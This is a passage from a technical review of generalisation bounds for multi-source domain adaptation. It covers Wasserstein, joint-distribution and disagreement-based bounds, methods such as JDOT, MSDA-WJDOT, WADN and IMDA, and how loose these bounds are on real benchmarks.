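where S_α is the weighted mixture of the sources' labelled examples. The proof is short. Take any plan, and suppose it turns the source example (x, r) into the target example (x′, r′). By the triangle inequality,

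|h(x′) − r′| ≤ |h(x′) − h(x)| + |h(x) − r| + |r − r′| ≤ |h(x) − r| + c.

Averaging over the plan shows that ε_T(h) is at most ε_α(h) plus the plan's average cost. The same argument works with source and target exchanged, and choosing the plan with the lowest average cost proves the theorem. The proof does not use the hypothesis h*, so the bound has no λ, and K appears once instead of twice.

This bound is never looser than the mixture form of the three-term bound. To see why, take the cheapest plan for the inputs alone and let each point keep its own label. Moving the inputs costs K·W1. The labels of two matched points differ by at most

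|r − h*(x)| + |h*(x) − h*(x′)| + |h*(x′) − r′|,

which averages at most λ_α + K·W1. Hence J(S_α, T) ≤ 2K·W1(μ_α, μ_T) + λ_α.

The reversed-intervals example shows the difference. After the bad alignment, both domains are uniform between 0 and 1 but have opposite labels at each point. With K = 5, a classifier that rises from 0 to 1 around the midpoint has a source error of 0.05 and a target error of 0.95. W1 is 0, but J is 0.9. The optimal plan moves source points within 0.1 of the midpoint to their mirror images, where the target labels match, and changes the labels of the rest. The joint bound is 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, which equals the target error, whereas the three-term bound is 1.05.

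The joint distance is less useful under label shift. Suppose again that normal patches lie at 0 and tumour patches at 1, and that tumour patches make up half of the source and 90% of the target. With K = 1, the transport plan must move 40% of the mass a distance of 1 and also change its label, so J is 0.8. The bound for h(z) = z is then 0.8, even though this classifier makes no errors in either domain.

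The main obstacle is that J(S_α, T) depends on the target labels. Chen and Marchand point out that with unlimited labelled target data, minimising this bound cannot beat minimising the target error directly. They recommend the joint distance when target labels are few.

### Pseudo-labels bring λ back

Without target labels, we can pair each target input x with the model's own prediction h(x) and compute the distance J(S_α, T_h), where T_h is the distribution of these pairs. But the theorem no longer applies directly, because h has zero error on T_h by construction.

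To get a valid bound, start as in the original proof:

ε_T(h) ≤ E_T|h − h*| + ε_T(h*).

The first term on the right is the error of h* on T_h, where the label of x is h(x). Applying the theorem to h* instead of h, we find that this error is at most ε_α(h*) + J(S_α, T_h). Therefore

ε_T(h) ≤ J(S_α, T_h) + λ_α.

The joint error is back. The source error no longer has its own term, because J already compares source labels with target predictions.

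The measurable part of this bound is at least as tight as before, but the improvement is limited. If h also has Lipschitz constant at most K, then

max(ε_α(h), K·W1) ≤ J(S_α, T_h) ≤ ε_α(h) + 2K·W1.

The lower limit holds because moving the inputs alone contributes at least K·W1 to the joint distance J, and because h has no error on T_h, so its source error is at most J. Using the joint distance can therefore reduce the measurable part of the bound by at most a factor of three. With a source error of 0.05, W1 = 0.2 and K = 5, the measurable part was 2.05 and is now at least 1, so the bound is still vacuous.

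Confident wrong predictions can make the measured distance zero. Suppose that in every source, half the patches have feature value 0 and are normal, and the other half have feature value 1 and are tumour. The target has the same feature values in the same proportions, but every label is reversed. The classifier h(z) = z fits all the sources and outputs exactly 0 or 1 for every target patch. T_h is then identical to S_α, so J(S_α, T_h) is 0 and training has nothing left to reduce, even though the target error is 1. If the joint distance used the true target labels, it would also be 1 for K at least 1. The bound still holds, but only because λ_α is 1.

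More generally, replacing the pseudo-label of x with its true label costs |h(x) − r_T(x)|. Averaging this over the target gives

|J(S_α, T_h) − J(S_α, T)| ≤ ε_T(h).

So we can trust the pseudo-labelled distance as a substitute for the true one only if the target error is already small, and whether it is small is what we wanted to find out.

Chen and Marchand prove a version for networks that also train the feature extractor. Their joint error uses the best combination of extractor and classifier, so poor features cannot raise it. Instead, their bound has an extra term, which is K times an average over the pairs of points that the plan matches. The quantity averaged is a pair's distance under the ideal extractor minus its distance under the trained one. If the ideal extractor leaves the reversed intervals where they were, the bad alignment matches points that are 2 apart under that extractor,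 and the term is 2K. Chen and Marchand acknowledge that the term may grow as training reduces J. They also list the accumulation of pseudo-label errors as a limitation of their method.

### Training the classifier and the plan together

Pseudo-labels in transport predate this analysis. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, introduced a method called JDOT, which looks for a classifier f and a transport plan γ that together minimise

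Σ γ_ij·[β·d(x_i, x_j) + L(y_i, f(x_j))].

Here i runs over source examples and j over target inputs, L is a loss, and β sets the importance of feature distance relative to label loss. The algorithm alternates between solving an ordinary transport problem for γ with f fixed, and training f with γ fixed to give each target input the labels of the source examples matched to it. If a target patch receives 70% of its mass from tumour patches and 30% from normal ones, it counts as a tumour example with weight 0.7 and a normal example with weight 0.3.

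The choice of β matters, and Courty and colleagues suggest setting it to 1 divided by the largest distance between a source point and a target point. This worked very well in two of their three experiments, and tuning β sometimes gave better results. The labelled barycentres of Montesuma and colleagues (2025) use a similar cost.

Turrisi and colleagues extend JDOT to several sources by replacing the single source with the mixture S_α and learning α as well. They call the method MSDA-WJDOT. For absolute loss and outputs between 0 and 1, their theorem becomes

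ε_T(f) ≤ Ĵ(S_α, T_f) + sampling term + λ_α + φ(β).

The first term is the joint distance between the samples, with β in place of K, and it is the only term the algorithm minimises. The joint error λ_α is the same as before.

The last term is new and comes from a condition that Courty and colleagues call probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. Let φ(β) be the share of the plan's mass for which the outputs of h* at the two matched points differ by more than β times the distance between the points. The difference is at most 1 on that share and at most β times the distance on the rest, so the average difference is at most β times the average distance plus φ(β). This bound replaces the slope limit in the proof.

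This relaxation can tighten the bound considerably because the slope of h* matters only between matched pairs. Suppose h* needs a slope of 5 to separate a few difficult patches, but has a slope of at most 1 between 97% of the matched pairs. If those pairs are 0.2 apart on average, using β = 1 instead of 5 reduces the input-distance term from 1.0 to 0.2 and adds 0.03 for φ. Computing φ(β) requires target labels, however, because it depends on h*. It also depends on the plan, which changes during training.

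The sampling term also has problems. Courty and colleagues print it with 1/√N for each sample, but Turrisi and colleagues print it with 1/N, which fails even in the earlier two-point example. Both versions also leave out the dimension, as does the bound of Redko and colleagues. The one-sided argument on held-out data avoids both problems. The largest possible cost is now 1 + βD instead of D, so with β = 5, D = 1 and 10,000 points per domain, the slack is about 0.10.

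### Learning the source weights

MSDA-WJDOT starts with equal source weights α. In each round it solves the transport problem, takes gradient steps for the classifier and α, and then moves α to the nearest set of valid weights. The gradient for α_j is the average dual variable of the examples from source j, so sources that are harder to match to the target lose weight. (The paper multiplies the sum of these variables by the number of examples, but by the chain rule the sum should be divided by that number.) Turrisi and colleagues first tried JDOT's alternating procedure, but it often got stuck at poor solutions once α could vary.

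The feature extractor stays fixed. If no suitable one exists, they train one beforehand on all the sources, with a separate classifier for each source to preserve differences between the sources. They decide when to stop training by measuring how tightly the target features cluster around the centres of their predicted classes. This needs no target labels, but it would not detect the reversed clusters described above, because those clusters are perfectly tight.

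Turrisi and colleagues first tested the method on three classes of simulated points, rotating each source by a different angle. The method put most of its weight on the sources whose angles were closest to the target's and clearly outperformed the other adaptation methods. With 30 sources, they also used the target labels to estimate an upper limit on λ_α. It was 0.57 for the learned weights, against 0.64 for equal weights and an average of 0.65 for random ones. Minimising the joint distance therefore also reduced the joint error in this case, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Because the classes overlapped, some mistakes were unavoidable, and λ_α counts these once for the sources and once for the target. This is why 0.57 is close to twice the lowest error that any classifier could achieve.

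They also tested the method on photographs of objects from four collections and on audio clips of music or speech with different background noises. The table shows the accuracy for each task in per cent, averaged over its four targets.

| Method | Objects | Music or speech |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 89.8 | 74.4 |
| Reweighted source examples | 93.5 | 85.0 |
| JDOT on pooled sources | 90.9 | 88.6 |
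| Barycentre with class regularisation | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| MSDA-WJDOT | 92.4 | 90.3 |

On the audio task, the second, third and fifth rows use the extractor trained on all the sources. MSDA-WJDOT averaged 79.4% without it, so the extractor made a larger difference than learning the weights, which added 1.7 points over JDOT on pooled sources. Turrisi and colleagues call MSDA-WJDOT state of the art because it had the best average rank on both tasks, but reweighting had higher average accuracy on objects, and Montesuma and Mboula's barycentre method did on both tasks. The audio test sets had only about a dozen clips at most.

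On the object photographs, the learned α put all the weight on a single source for every target. This is unsurprising, since the objective does not reward spreading the weight.

### When the class proportions differ

With fixed source weights, joint alignment can favour a wrong classifier over the correct one under label shift, although Chen and Marchand argue that it corrects label shift automatically. Suppose normal patches are again at 0 and tumour patches at 1, but tumour makes up 30% of the source and 90% of the target. With K = 1, the correct target labels give J = 1.2, because 60% of the mass must change both position and label. Calling every target patch normal gives J = 0.9, because 60% of the mass must still change position but only 30% must change label. Minimising J therefore selects the second classifier, which is wrong on 90% of the target.

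Learning α can solve this if the sources differ. Adding a second source with 95% tumour would allow a mixture with exactly 90% tumour, and J would be 0 for the correct labels. Turrisi and colleagues simulated this with 20 sources whose class shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Their method gave more weight to sources with shares close to the target's and was always more accurate than JCPOT, an earlier method designed for label shift.

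*Optimal transport for multi-source domain adaptation under target shift* (Redko, Courty, Flamary and Tuia, 2019) presents JCPOT, which assumes that the domains differ only by label shift. It reweights the classes in each source to a common set of proportions and looks for the proportions that bring the reweighted sources closest to the target. In the example, a source reweighted to a tumour share of p is |p − 0.9| from the target. This distance is smallest at p = 0.9, so JCPOT estimates the target share correctly. According to Turrisi and colleagues, JCPOT's generalisation bound shows that estimating the target proportions is the key to good performance.

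The assumption is essential. If a different stain moved the target's tumour patches from 1 to 0.4, they would be closer to the source's normal patches than to its tumour patches, and the estimated tumour share would be 0. On the object photographs, where the collections differ in more than class proportions, JCPOT averaged 83.2%, below the 89.8% without adaptation.

Shui and colleagues allow the appearance of each class to change as well. Their bound compares the domains one class at a time:

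ε_T(h) ≤ Σ α_j·[ε_j^w(h) + K·D_j].

Here ε_j^w is the error on source j after reweighting its classes to the target's proportions. D_j is the W1 distance between source j and the target within each class, averaged over classes using the target's proportions. The proof uses only duality. For a fixed label y, the loss |h(x) − y| has Lipschitz constant at most K, so its average over the target's examples of that class exceeds the source's average by at most K times the W1 distance between source and target within that class.

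For separated classes with different proportions, this bound is 0, which equals the true error, whereas the joint distance gave 0.8. The bound also has no λ term. But computing it requires target labels, because it depends on the target's class proportions and on the distribution of each target class.

To use the bound without target labels, WADN assumes generalised label shift, meaning that some features make each class look the same in every domain. It estimates the target's class shares from the classifier's error rates on the source and its predictions on the target. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal patches on the source, and 74% of all patches on the target. Solving 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74 gives a tumour share of 0.8. If a new stain reduced the detection rate on the target to 70%, the classifier would flag only 58% of patches and the estimate would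 fall to 0.6, even though the true share was still 0.8.

WADN then aligns the classes by moving the centre of each source class towards the centre of the corresponding pseudo-labelled target class and by training one critic per source on reweighted source examples. The critics' best gap can be smaller than the average within-class distance, because a critic that takes only feature vectors as input cannot treat the classes separately. Shui and colleagues state that the gap and the distance are equal, but when the two clusters have reversed labels, the gap is 0 even though every class is a distance of 1 from its counterpart.

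Hierarchical transport instead matches whole groups of points, such as source classes and target clusters, using the Wasserstein distance between two groups as the transport cost. Any plan for matching the groups also gives a plan for matching the points, so the hierarchical distance is at least W1. It can therefore replace W1 in the three-term bound but cannot make the bound tighter, and reversed clusters would still match at zero transport cost.

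Chen and Marchand compared WADN with their own method, IMDA, which minimises the pseudo-labelled joint distance and learns α. They used a benchmark from Shui and colleagues that drops half of the negative reviews, or half of the digits 5 to 9, from every source. The table shows average target accuracy in per cent without target labels.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.81 | 79.05 |
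| DANN | 72.00 | 80.52 |
| MDAN | 73.30 | 80.81 |
| MDMN | 74.99 | 81.00 |
| DARN | 74.45 | 80.87 |
| WADN | 79.34 | 83.21 |
| IMDA | 79.68 | 83.02 |

The two methods that use labels in the alignment did best on both datasets, by 4 to 5 points on reviews and about 2 on digits. Every source lost the same share of examples, so IMDA's improvement cannot come from choosing sources with better proportions. But on the USPS digits, IMDA scored 84.45%, below the 86.02% without adaptation.

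Chen and Marchand dropped varying shares of the negative reviews, from 10% to 90%, and IMDA outperformed WADN when the share was high. They attribute this to WADN's estimates of the class proportions, which get worse as its predictions do. In a separate test, they gave both methods labels for 10% of the target sample. WADN then did better when more than half of the negative reviews were missing, because it could estimate the class proportions directly from true labels.

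### A bound that depends on the training algorithm

IMDA comes with its own finite-sample guarantee. Averaged over repeated training runs, the target error is at most the measured joint distance, plus the joint-error terms described above, plus

√(2σ²·(Σ α_j²/m_j + 1/m_T)·I).

Here m_j and m_T are the sample sizes, and σ describes the spread of the critic's values (σ = 1/2 is enough if the values lie in a range of width 1). I is the mutual information between the trained parameters and the training data. It measures how much the parameters reveal about the particular sample. It is 0 if training ignores the data and large if the network memorises them.

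With σ = 1/2, three equally weighted sources of 10,000 examples each, and 10,000 target inputs, this term is 0.1 when I is 150 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) and 1 when I is 15,000 nats.

In one step of their proof, Chen and Marchand treat the empirical distance as correct on average for parameters that do not depend on the data. It is actually too large on average, but because the error is in this direction, the result still holds when the critic's values are bounded.

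Computing I for a neural network is hard, so they bound it using the gradients. Their theorem covers training that adds random noise to every update. Each update then reveals at most its squared length divided by twice the noise variance, and I is at most the sum of these amounts.

Suppose a network takes 1,000 updates, each of length 0.1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every parameter. Each update contributes 0.5 nats, so I is at most 500 and the term is 0.18. But if the network has a million parameters, the noise in each update has a total length of about 100, a thousand times the length of the update. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 raises the term to about 18, and the noise is still ten times longer than the update.

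Chen and Marchand describe the gradient estimate as "nonvacuous". They report no numerical value for the bound, so they do not show that it falls below the largest possible error. The word better fits a weaker claim, that the estimate is finite and a learner can calculate it during training. IMDA uses the estimate to choose α, and the penalty for concentrating on a few sources grows as the gradients accumulate. The experiments depart from the theory. Their loss, the negative log-likelihood, does not satisfy the required triangle inequality, and the listed settings include the Adadelta optimiser but no noise level.

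### Replacing λ with an assumption about labels

*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, by Lee and Raginsky, removes λ without target labels or pseudo-labels by restricting how the domains can differ. Lee and Raginsky assume that an invertible map turns source inputs into target inputs, that this map is the optimal transport plan, and that it preserves each input's label probabilities. A change of scanner that shifts all the images slightly could satisfy these assumptions.

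Under this assumption, the joint distance equals the distance between the inputs. Moving each example along the map changes only its input, so the label part of the cost is zero, and no plan can cost less than the cheapest plan for the inputs alone. In the notation used here, J(S, T) = K·W1. The first theorem of this section then gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + K·W1(μ_S, μ_T).

With a source error of 0.05, K = 1 and W1 = 0.2, the bound is 0.25, compared with 0.47 for the three-term bound with λ = 0.02. Almost everything in it can be measured from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

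Lee and Raginsky use the assumption to train a classifier rather than to certify an existing one. They estimate the distance from unlabelled data, add an allowance for sampling error, and call the result R. Their method then picks the hypothesis whose worst-case error is smallest over all joint distributions within R of the source sample. Leaving out sampling error, let ĥ be this hypothesis, let h_T be the best one for the target, and write worst(h) for the largest error of h on any distribution within R of the source. If each hypothesis's loss has Lipschitz constant at most L as a function of the whole example, then

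ε_T(ĥ) ≤ worst(ĥ) ≤ worst(h_T) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + 2LR.

The first step holds because the target is one of the distributions considered, and the last holds because any two of these distributions are at most 2R apart. With finite samples, the full theorem adds terms that depend on the richness of the hypothesis class and shrink like 1/√n, while the allowance in R shrinks at the slow, dimension-dependent rate.

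The assumption rules out label shift, because if every input keeps its label probabilities, the class proportions must be the same in both domains. It is also not enough for some invertible map to preserve the labels, because that map may not minimize transport cost. On the original reversed intervals, the map from x to 1 − x takes the source to the target and preserves every label. Moving every point 2 to the right reverses every label, but its transport cost is no higher, and for squared distance it is strictly lower.

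## How loose are the bounds on real data?

A bound on target error can certify an error rate, rank models or sources, or suggest a training objective. Certification is the most demanding use, because every term must be known and the total must be small. Ranking requires only that the order be right. A training objective can work even if its value is wrong, as with the critics whose gradients were much better than their estimates of W1.

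There is very little published evidence on using these bounds for certification. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 adaptation bounds, including the Wasserstein bounds of Redko, Shen and Courty and their colleagues. None of the 25 papers had calculated its whole bound. There appears to be no published value for the multi-source Wasserstein bound either, since Chen and Marchand gave only a method for estimating part of theirs. The best we can do is examine each term separately, then look at the most similar bounds that someone has evaluated.

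### The Lipschitz constant of a real network

The source error is easy to measure on held-out labelled data, but K, the network's Lipschitz constant, is much harder to compute. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, is linear within each of a vast number of regions. K is the steepest slope in any region, so an exact calculation would have to check them all, as *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) explains. Computing K exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network.

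The usual substitute is to find the most that each layer can stretch a distance, called its spectral norm, and multiply these norms together. The product is a valid upper limit but often far too large. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its slope is 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The second layer subtracts one number from the other, which can stretch them by another √2, so multiplying the two factors gives an upper bound of 2 on the slope. This bound is too large because only one of the two ReLU units is active at a time. Ten of these blocks in a row still compute x, but the product is 1,024. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product allows for any activation with slopes between −1 and 1, and ignores that the slopes of common activations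 are never negative.

The largest slope measured across many data points is a lower limit on a network's Lipschitz constant. The table compares this with the upper limit for three small networks, two from *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) and one from *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023).

| Network | Product of layer norms | Steepest slope found on data |
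|---|---|---|
| First network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis* | 997.5 | 27.9 |
| Second network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis* | 727.1 | 19.3 |
| Two-dimensional example, Khromov and Singh | 389.1 | 135.8 |

A more careful method reduced the upper limit for the first network to 406.7, still 15 times the steepest slope found. For ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the upper and lower limits after training on ImageNet. They argue that the true constant is close to the lower limit. In their two-dimensional example, checking a million points raised the steepest slope found only from 135.8 to 144.2. However, a certificate needs an upper limit, and checking a sample of points can't rule out a steeper slope elsewhere.

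These slopes are for raw outputs. Converting a raw output to a probability with the sigmoid function divides the slope by at least 4, so 27.9 becomes at most about 7. The distance term 2K·W1 is then below 1 if W1 is below 0.07. With the product of norms instead, W1 would have to be below 0.002.

Attention layers make the bounds even looser. Khromov and Singh note that vision transformers have no finite upper limit of this kind. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Skianis, 2025) applies the bound of Shen and colleagues to networks whose input is a set of vectors, such as all the patches from a slide. Averaging the vectors has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when W1 measures the distance between sets. Attention, which weights the average by values that depend on the vectors, may not have a finite constant. If the vectors have bounded length,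 the constant for sets of a fixed size is finite, but it may be very large.

### Measuring the distance just before the last layer

We can avoid most of this difficulty by measuring W1 between the feature vectors that enter the last layer. If that layer is linear, with weights w, and a sigmoid follows it, then K is at most ‖w‖/4. Suppose we scale the feature vectors so that none is longer than 1, and the network outputs 0.99 for some tumour patch and 0.01 for some normal one. The raw outputs differ by 9.2, while the feature vectors are at most 2 apart, so ‖w‖ is at least 4.6 and K is at least 1.15.

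The distance term is then at least 2.3·W1. If W1 is estimated from 10,000 held-out points per domain, the sampling slack adds 0.08. The empirical distance also tends to overestimate W1, which can matter more. If the features filled a five-dimensional ball, two samples from the same hospital would give a distance term of at least 0.30 on average. This already exceeds the 0.25 limit for certifying a misclassification rate below 50%, before adding any source error or λ. If the features formed tight clusters, the overestimate would be much smaller, so a useful certificate is possible in principle.

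*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) derives a Wasserstein bound with the familiar trade-off between a gentle slope and a good fit, and notes that the bound may be U-shaped as a function of the slope limit. The paper recommends another of its bounds instead, because two steps in the proof of the Wasserstein bound are very pessimistic.

*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) estimates the last term, the joint error λ, on image and text datasets by training one model on labelled source and target samples together. The model's combined error on those samples was usually close to 0. On held-out data, after allowing for sampling error, the upper limits on λ varied widely and many were large. The near-zero errors are weaker evidence of a small λ than they seem, because a flexible network can memorise both samples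 even if their labelling rules conflict. The large upper limits show that certifying a small λ is hard even with target labels.

### Bounds that someone has evaluated

Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds for two tasks constructed to be favourable, with the same labelling rule in both domains and a source that covered the whole target. The first task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with MNIST and MNIST-M images mixed in different proportions in each domain. The second was to recognise chest X-rays with no disease finding, using 246,072 source images and 89,696 target images. In their standard form, all four bounds were still above 1 on both tasks.

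The bounds were loose mainly because of the term that accounts for finite samples. These are PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights. The finite-sample term grows with the KL divergence between that distribution and a reference distribution chosen without using the data. Training moves the weights far from any such reference, so the divergence is large.

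Differences between domains can multiply this allowance. One of the bounds reweights each source example by how much more common it is in the target. If the largest weight is β, the network distribution has divergence KL from the reference, and there are m source examples, its allowance is about

2β·KL/m

for one choice of its free constant. With KL = 5,000 and m = 50,000, this is 0.2 if the domains are identical. In both tasks the largest weight was about 11, which would make it 2.2.

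Breitholtz and Johansson reduced the divergence by training the reference network briefly on part of the source data and evaluating the bound on the rest. Some of the bounds then fell well below 1. The tightest contains a term that requires target labels. The reweighted bound was nearly as tight and doesn't require them, but they assumed that its weights were known exactly.

Of the four bounds, the one most similar to the Wasserstein bound uses MMD. Early in training, the distance between the raw images dominated this bound's value, and training the classifier could not reduce that distance. MMD is never larger than W1 measured with the same kernel, so a Wasserstein version would have been at least as loose.

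### Bounding the error by looking for disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get much smaller numbers by bounding the error of one trained classifier instead of a whole class. Let the disagreement between h and another classifier h′ be the share of inputs on which they give different answers. Define

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source.

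If h′ is the true labelling rule, disagreement is error, so the target error equals the source error plus Δ. The true rule is unknown on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train h′ to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. They assume that the resulting Δ is at least as large as the one for the true rule. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

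ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T)·log(1/δ)/(2·n_S·n_T)),

where the hats mark values measured on held-out samples. With 10,000 points per domain and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.034. With only 68 target points, as in some of their tests, it is at least 0.18.

The search for h′ covers linear classifiers on either the network's features or its raw outputs, and using the raw outputs gives a tighter bound. The assumption is plausible because the search is designed to find labels that make a particular classifier fail, whereas real labels are not chosen that way. There is no proof that the search will succeed, which is why the title calls the bound "almost" provable.

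Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, including the hospital slides. The table gives the bound's coverage, which is the share of shifts where the true error did not exceed the predicted error, and the average gap between the two. They report separate results for networks trained by domain-adversarial methods. The last row shows a method by Lu and colleagues that estimates error using optimal transport between the model's outputs on the target and the source labels.

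| Method | Coverage, other training | Average gap | Coverage, adversarial training | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, features | 100% | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 |
| Disagreement, raw outputs | 98.9% | 0.150 | 75.0% | 0.094 |
| Disagreement, raw outputs, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.083 | 41.7% | 0.064 |
| Optimal transport estimate | 25.6% | 0.069 | 18.3% | 0.081 |

The optimal transport estimate is usually closer to the true error than the disagreement bound is, but it is too low about three-quarters of the time. The disagreement bound almost always holds for ordinary networks, but it differs from the true error by 15 percentage points on average.

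Its coverage drops for adversarially trained networks, which is a serious drawback here. If h′ disagrees with h mostly on target inputs, then checking whether they disagree distinguishes the domains with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, averaged over the two domains. Adversarial training removes domain differences from the features, and the bound relies on those differences. In the reversed-intervals example, every h′ has Δ = 0 after alignment, so the bound is close to 0 for a classifier whose target error is 1. The Wasserstein bound remains valid there because it includes λ.

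Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, try to tighten the bound where the domains overlap. In an overlapping region, h′ is rewarded both for agreeing with h on source inputs and for disagreeing with it on target inputs. They found that this makes training unstable and the bound too pessimistic. They use a domain classifier to give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that resemble the source, and report tighter bounds that still have reliable coverage.

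This also assumes that errors inside the overlap contribute no more to the target error than to the source error. That can fail when the overlap region is more common in the target. For example, suppose h is wrong on half of the patches with a certain texture. If these make up 10% of source patches and 60% of target patches, they contribute 0.05 to the source error and 0.30 to the target error.

### Does a smaller distance mean a smaller error?

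Sicilia and colleagues used more than 12,000 models to test how well a distance ranks adaptation problems. They tested two classifier-based divergences related to the H-divergence, not W1. The fixed divergence covers all pairs of hypotheses, while the other covers only disagreement with the trained model. For each pair of domains, they compared each divergence with the absolute difference between the model's source and target errors. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

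| Data | Fixed divergence | Divergence for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Text discourse | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Object images | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

If we treat the two rankings as correlated normal variables, a correlation of 0.54 means that, for two randomly chosen problems, the one with the smaller divergence has the smaller error gap about 69% of the time. This falls to 55% for digits and 48% for reviews, which is no better than chance. Users usually choose between sources within one kind of data, so the correlations for single datasets are more relevant than the overall figure.

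This experiment did not test whether distance identifies the best source, so the direct evidence for Wasserstein distances comes from the small tests described earlier. The joint distance of Turrisi and colleagues favoured the right sources in a simulation, but W1 did not follow the target error in Redko and colleagues' rotated crescents. Distance can therefore help rule out a hospital whose images look very different, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two whose images look similar.

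Bounds have not been reliable for ranking models either. Breitholtz and Johansson found that the training step with the lowest bound was not the one with the lowest target error, because the divergence from the reference network kept growing during training. Across three network designs, the bounds tended to be lower for better-performing designs, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive.

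### Does the bound suggest a good training objective?

WDGRL, MDAN and MDMN usually beat training without adaptation in the papers that introduced them. Adversarial training does less well in independent benchmarks, but when comparing those results we have to check whether each method saw unlabelled target data.

Adversarial alignment did not improve average accuracy in DomainBed, the best-known benchmark. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tuned every method in the same way and tested it on a domain unseen in training. Plain training on the pooled sources averaged 66.6% accuracy over seven datasets. DANN, which could align the sources only with one another, averaged 66.1%, and the best method averaged 67.5%. DomainBed therefore tests whether aligning the sources helps on an unknown target, and the bounds in this report do not guarantee that it will.

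*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Bai and colleagues, 2019) introduced DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. The adaptation methods were trained with unlabelled target images, but DANN on the pooled sources still did no better than plain pooled training, which averaged about 33% accuracy. The paper's own method, which matches simple statistics of the features across all pairs of domains, reached 42.6%. The unlabelled target data were clearly useful, but DANN's single domain classifier did not make good use of them.

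The hospital benchmark gives a similar result. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, DANN reached 68.4% accuracy using unlabelled patches from the test hospital, while plain training with the same kind of image alterations reached 82.0%. Results varied by several points between runs. Pretraining the network on the unlabelled patches without any alignment reached 91.4%.

Recent work on large pretrained models mostly concerns unseen targets. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) cite 2025 work by Teterwak and colleagues as evidence that carefully tuned pooled training can compete with specialised methods. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) found that recent methods did well on images that the pretrained model already matched to the right class names, but that all the methods they tested struggled on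 the rest. Much of the recent progress on these benchmarks may therefore come from pretraining. We cannot infer from either result how a Wasserstein critic would perform on a large pretrained model with unlabelled target data.

Sicilia and colleagues examined how DANN affects the terms of the bound on digit datasets. DANN reduced the divergence for the trained model, but by less than one might expect. Networks that had moved further from their reference distribution tended to have a smaller joint error, but DANN reduced their divergence less. This suggests a trade-off between joint error and divergence in practice, as the theory in earlier sections predicts.

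### Holding out each source in turn

With several labelled sources, a simpler way to estimate the error at a new hospital is to train on all the sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each source. This measures real errors on a population the model has not seen, and it needs no Lipschitz constant, critic or λ.

The result applies to the target only if the target differs from the sources in the way the sources differ from one another. Suppose the hospitals are independent draws from one population of hospitals, and we test a fixed model at k of them. By symmetry, the chance that the model does worse at the next hospital than at all k is at most 1/(k + 1). With three test hospitals, the largest of the three errors is an upper limit with only 75% confidence, and 95% confidence would take 19 hospitals. These figures are approximate when we hold out each source in turn, because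 each test then uses a different model trained on fewer sources.

Results at two hospitals can differ a lot. Vadlamani and colleagues' network had accuracies 11 points apart at its two unseen hospitals, though its accuracy at the training hospitals was further from both.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which testing on held-out sources would not reveal a classifier's failure on the target. The classifier uses a feature that is reliable in both sources but pure noise in the target. Its error is 1% in one source, 4% in the other and 49% in the target. A second classifier uses a feature with a stable relation to the label, and its errors are 3%, 5% and 4%. Someone choosing by source error would pick the first classifier, despite its much higher target error.

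Jalaldoust and colleagues propose a worst-case calculation instead. The user draws a causal diagram of the variables and marks which mechanisms may differ in the target domain. The method then searches for the causal model with the largest target error among those that fit both the diagram and the source data. It needs no target data, but the result is only as reliable as the diagram. Drawing a diagram is difficult for images, where a single input has thousands of pixels.

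### How many domains and examples are enough?

Three papers from late 2026 are about how much source data a learner needs. All three concern targets unseen in training, so their results do not directly apply when unlabelled target data are available.

Dwork and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the domains. They assume that some hypothesis has an error of at most α on every source, and keep all hypotheses with an error of at most β on every source. The learner must do nearly as well on the target as the worst hypothesis that remains. For k sources and a hypothesis class of VC dimension d, a standard measure of flexibility, this takes about

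k·d·β/(β − α)²

labelled examples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. With α = 0.05, β = 0.10 and d = 1,000, that is 120,000 examples for three hospitals and 4 million for 100.

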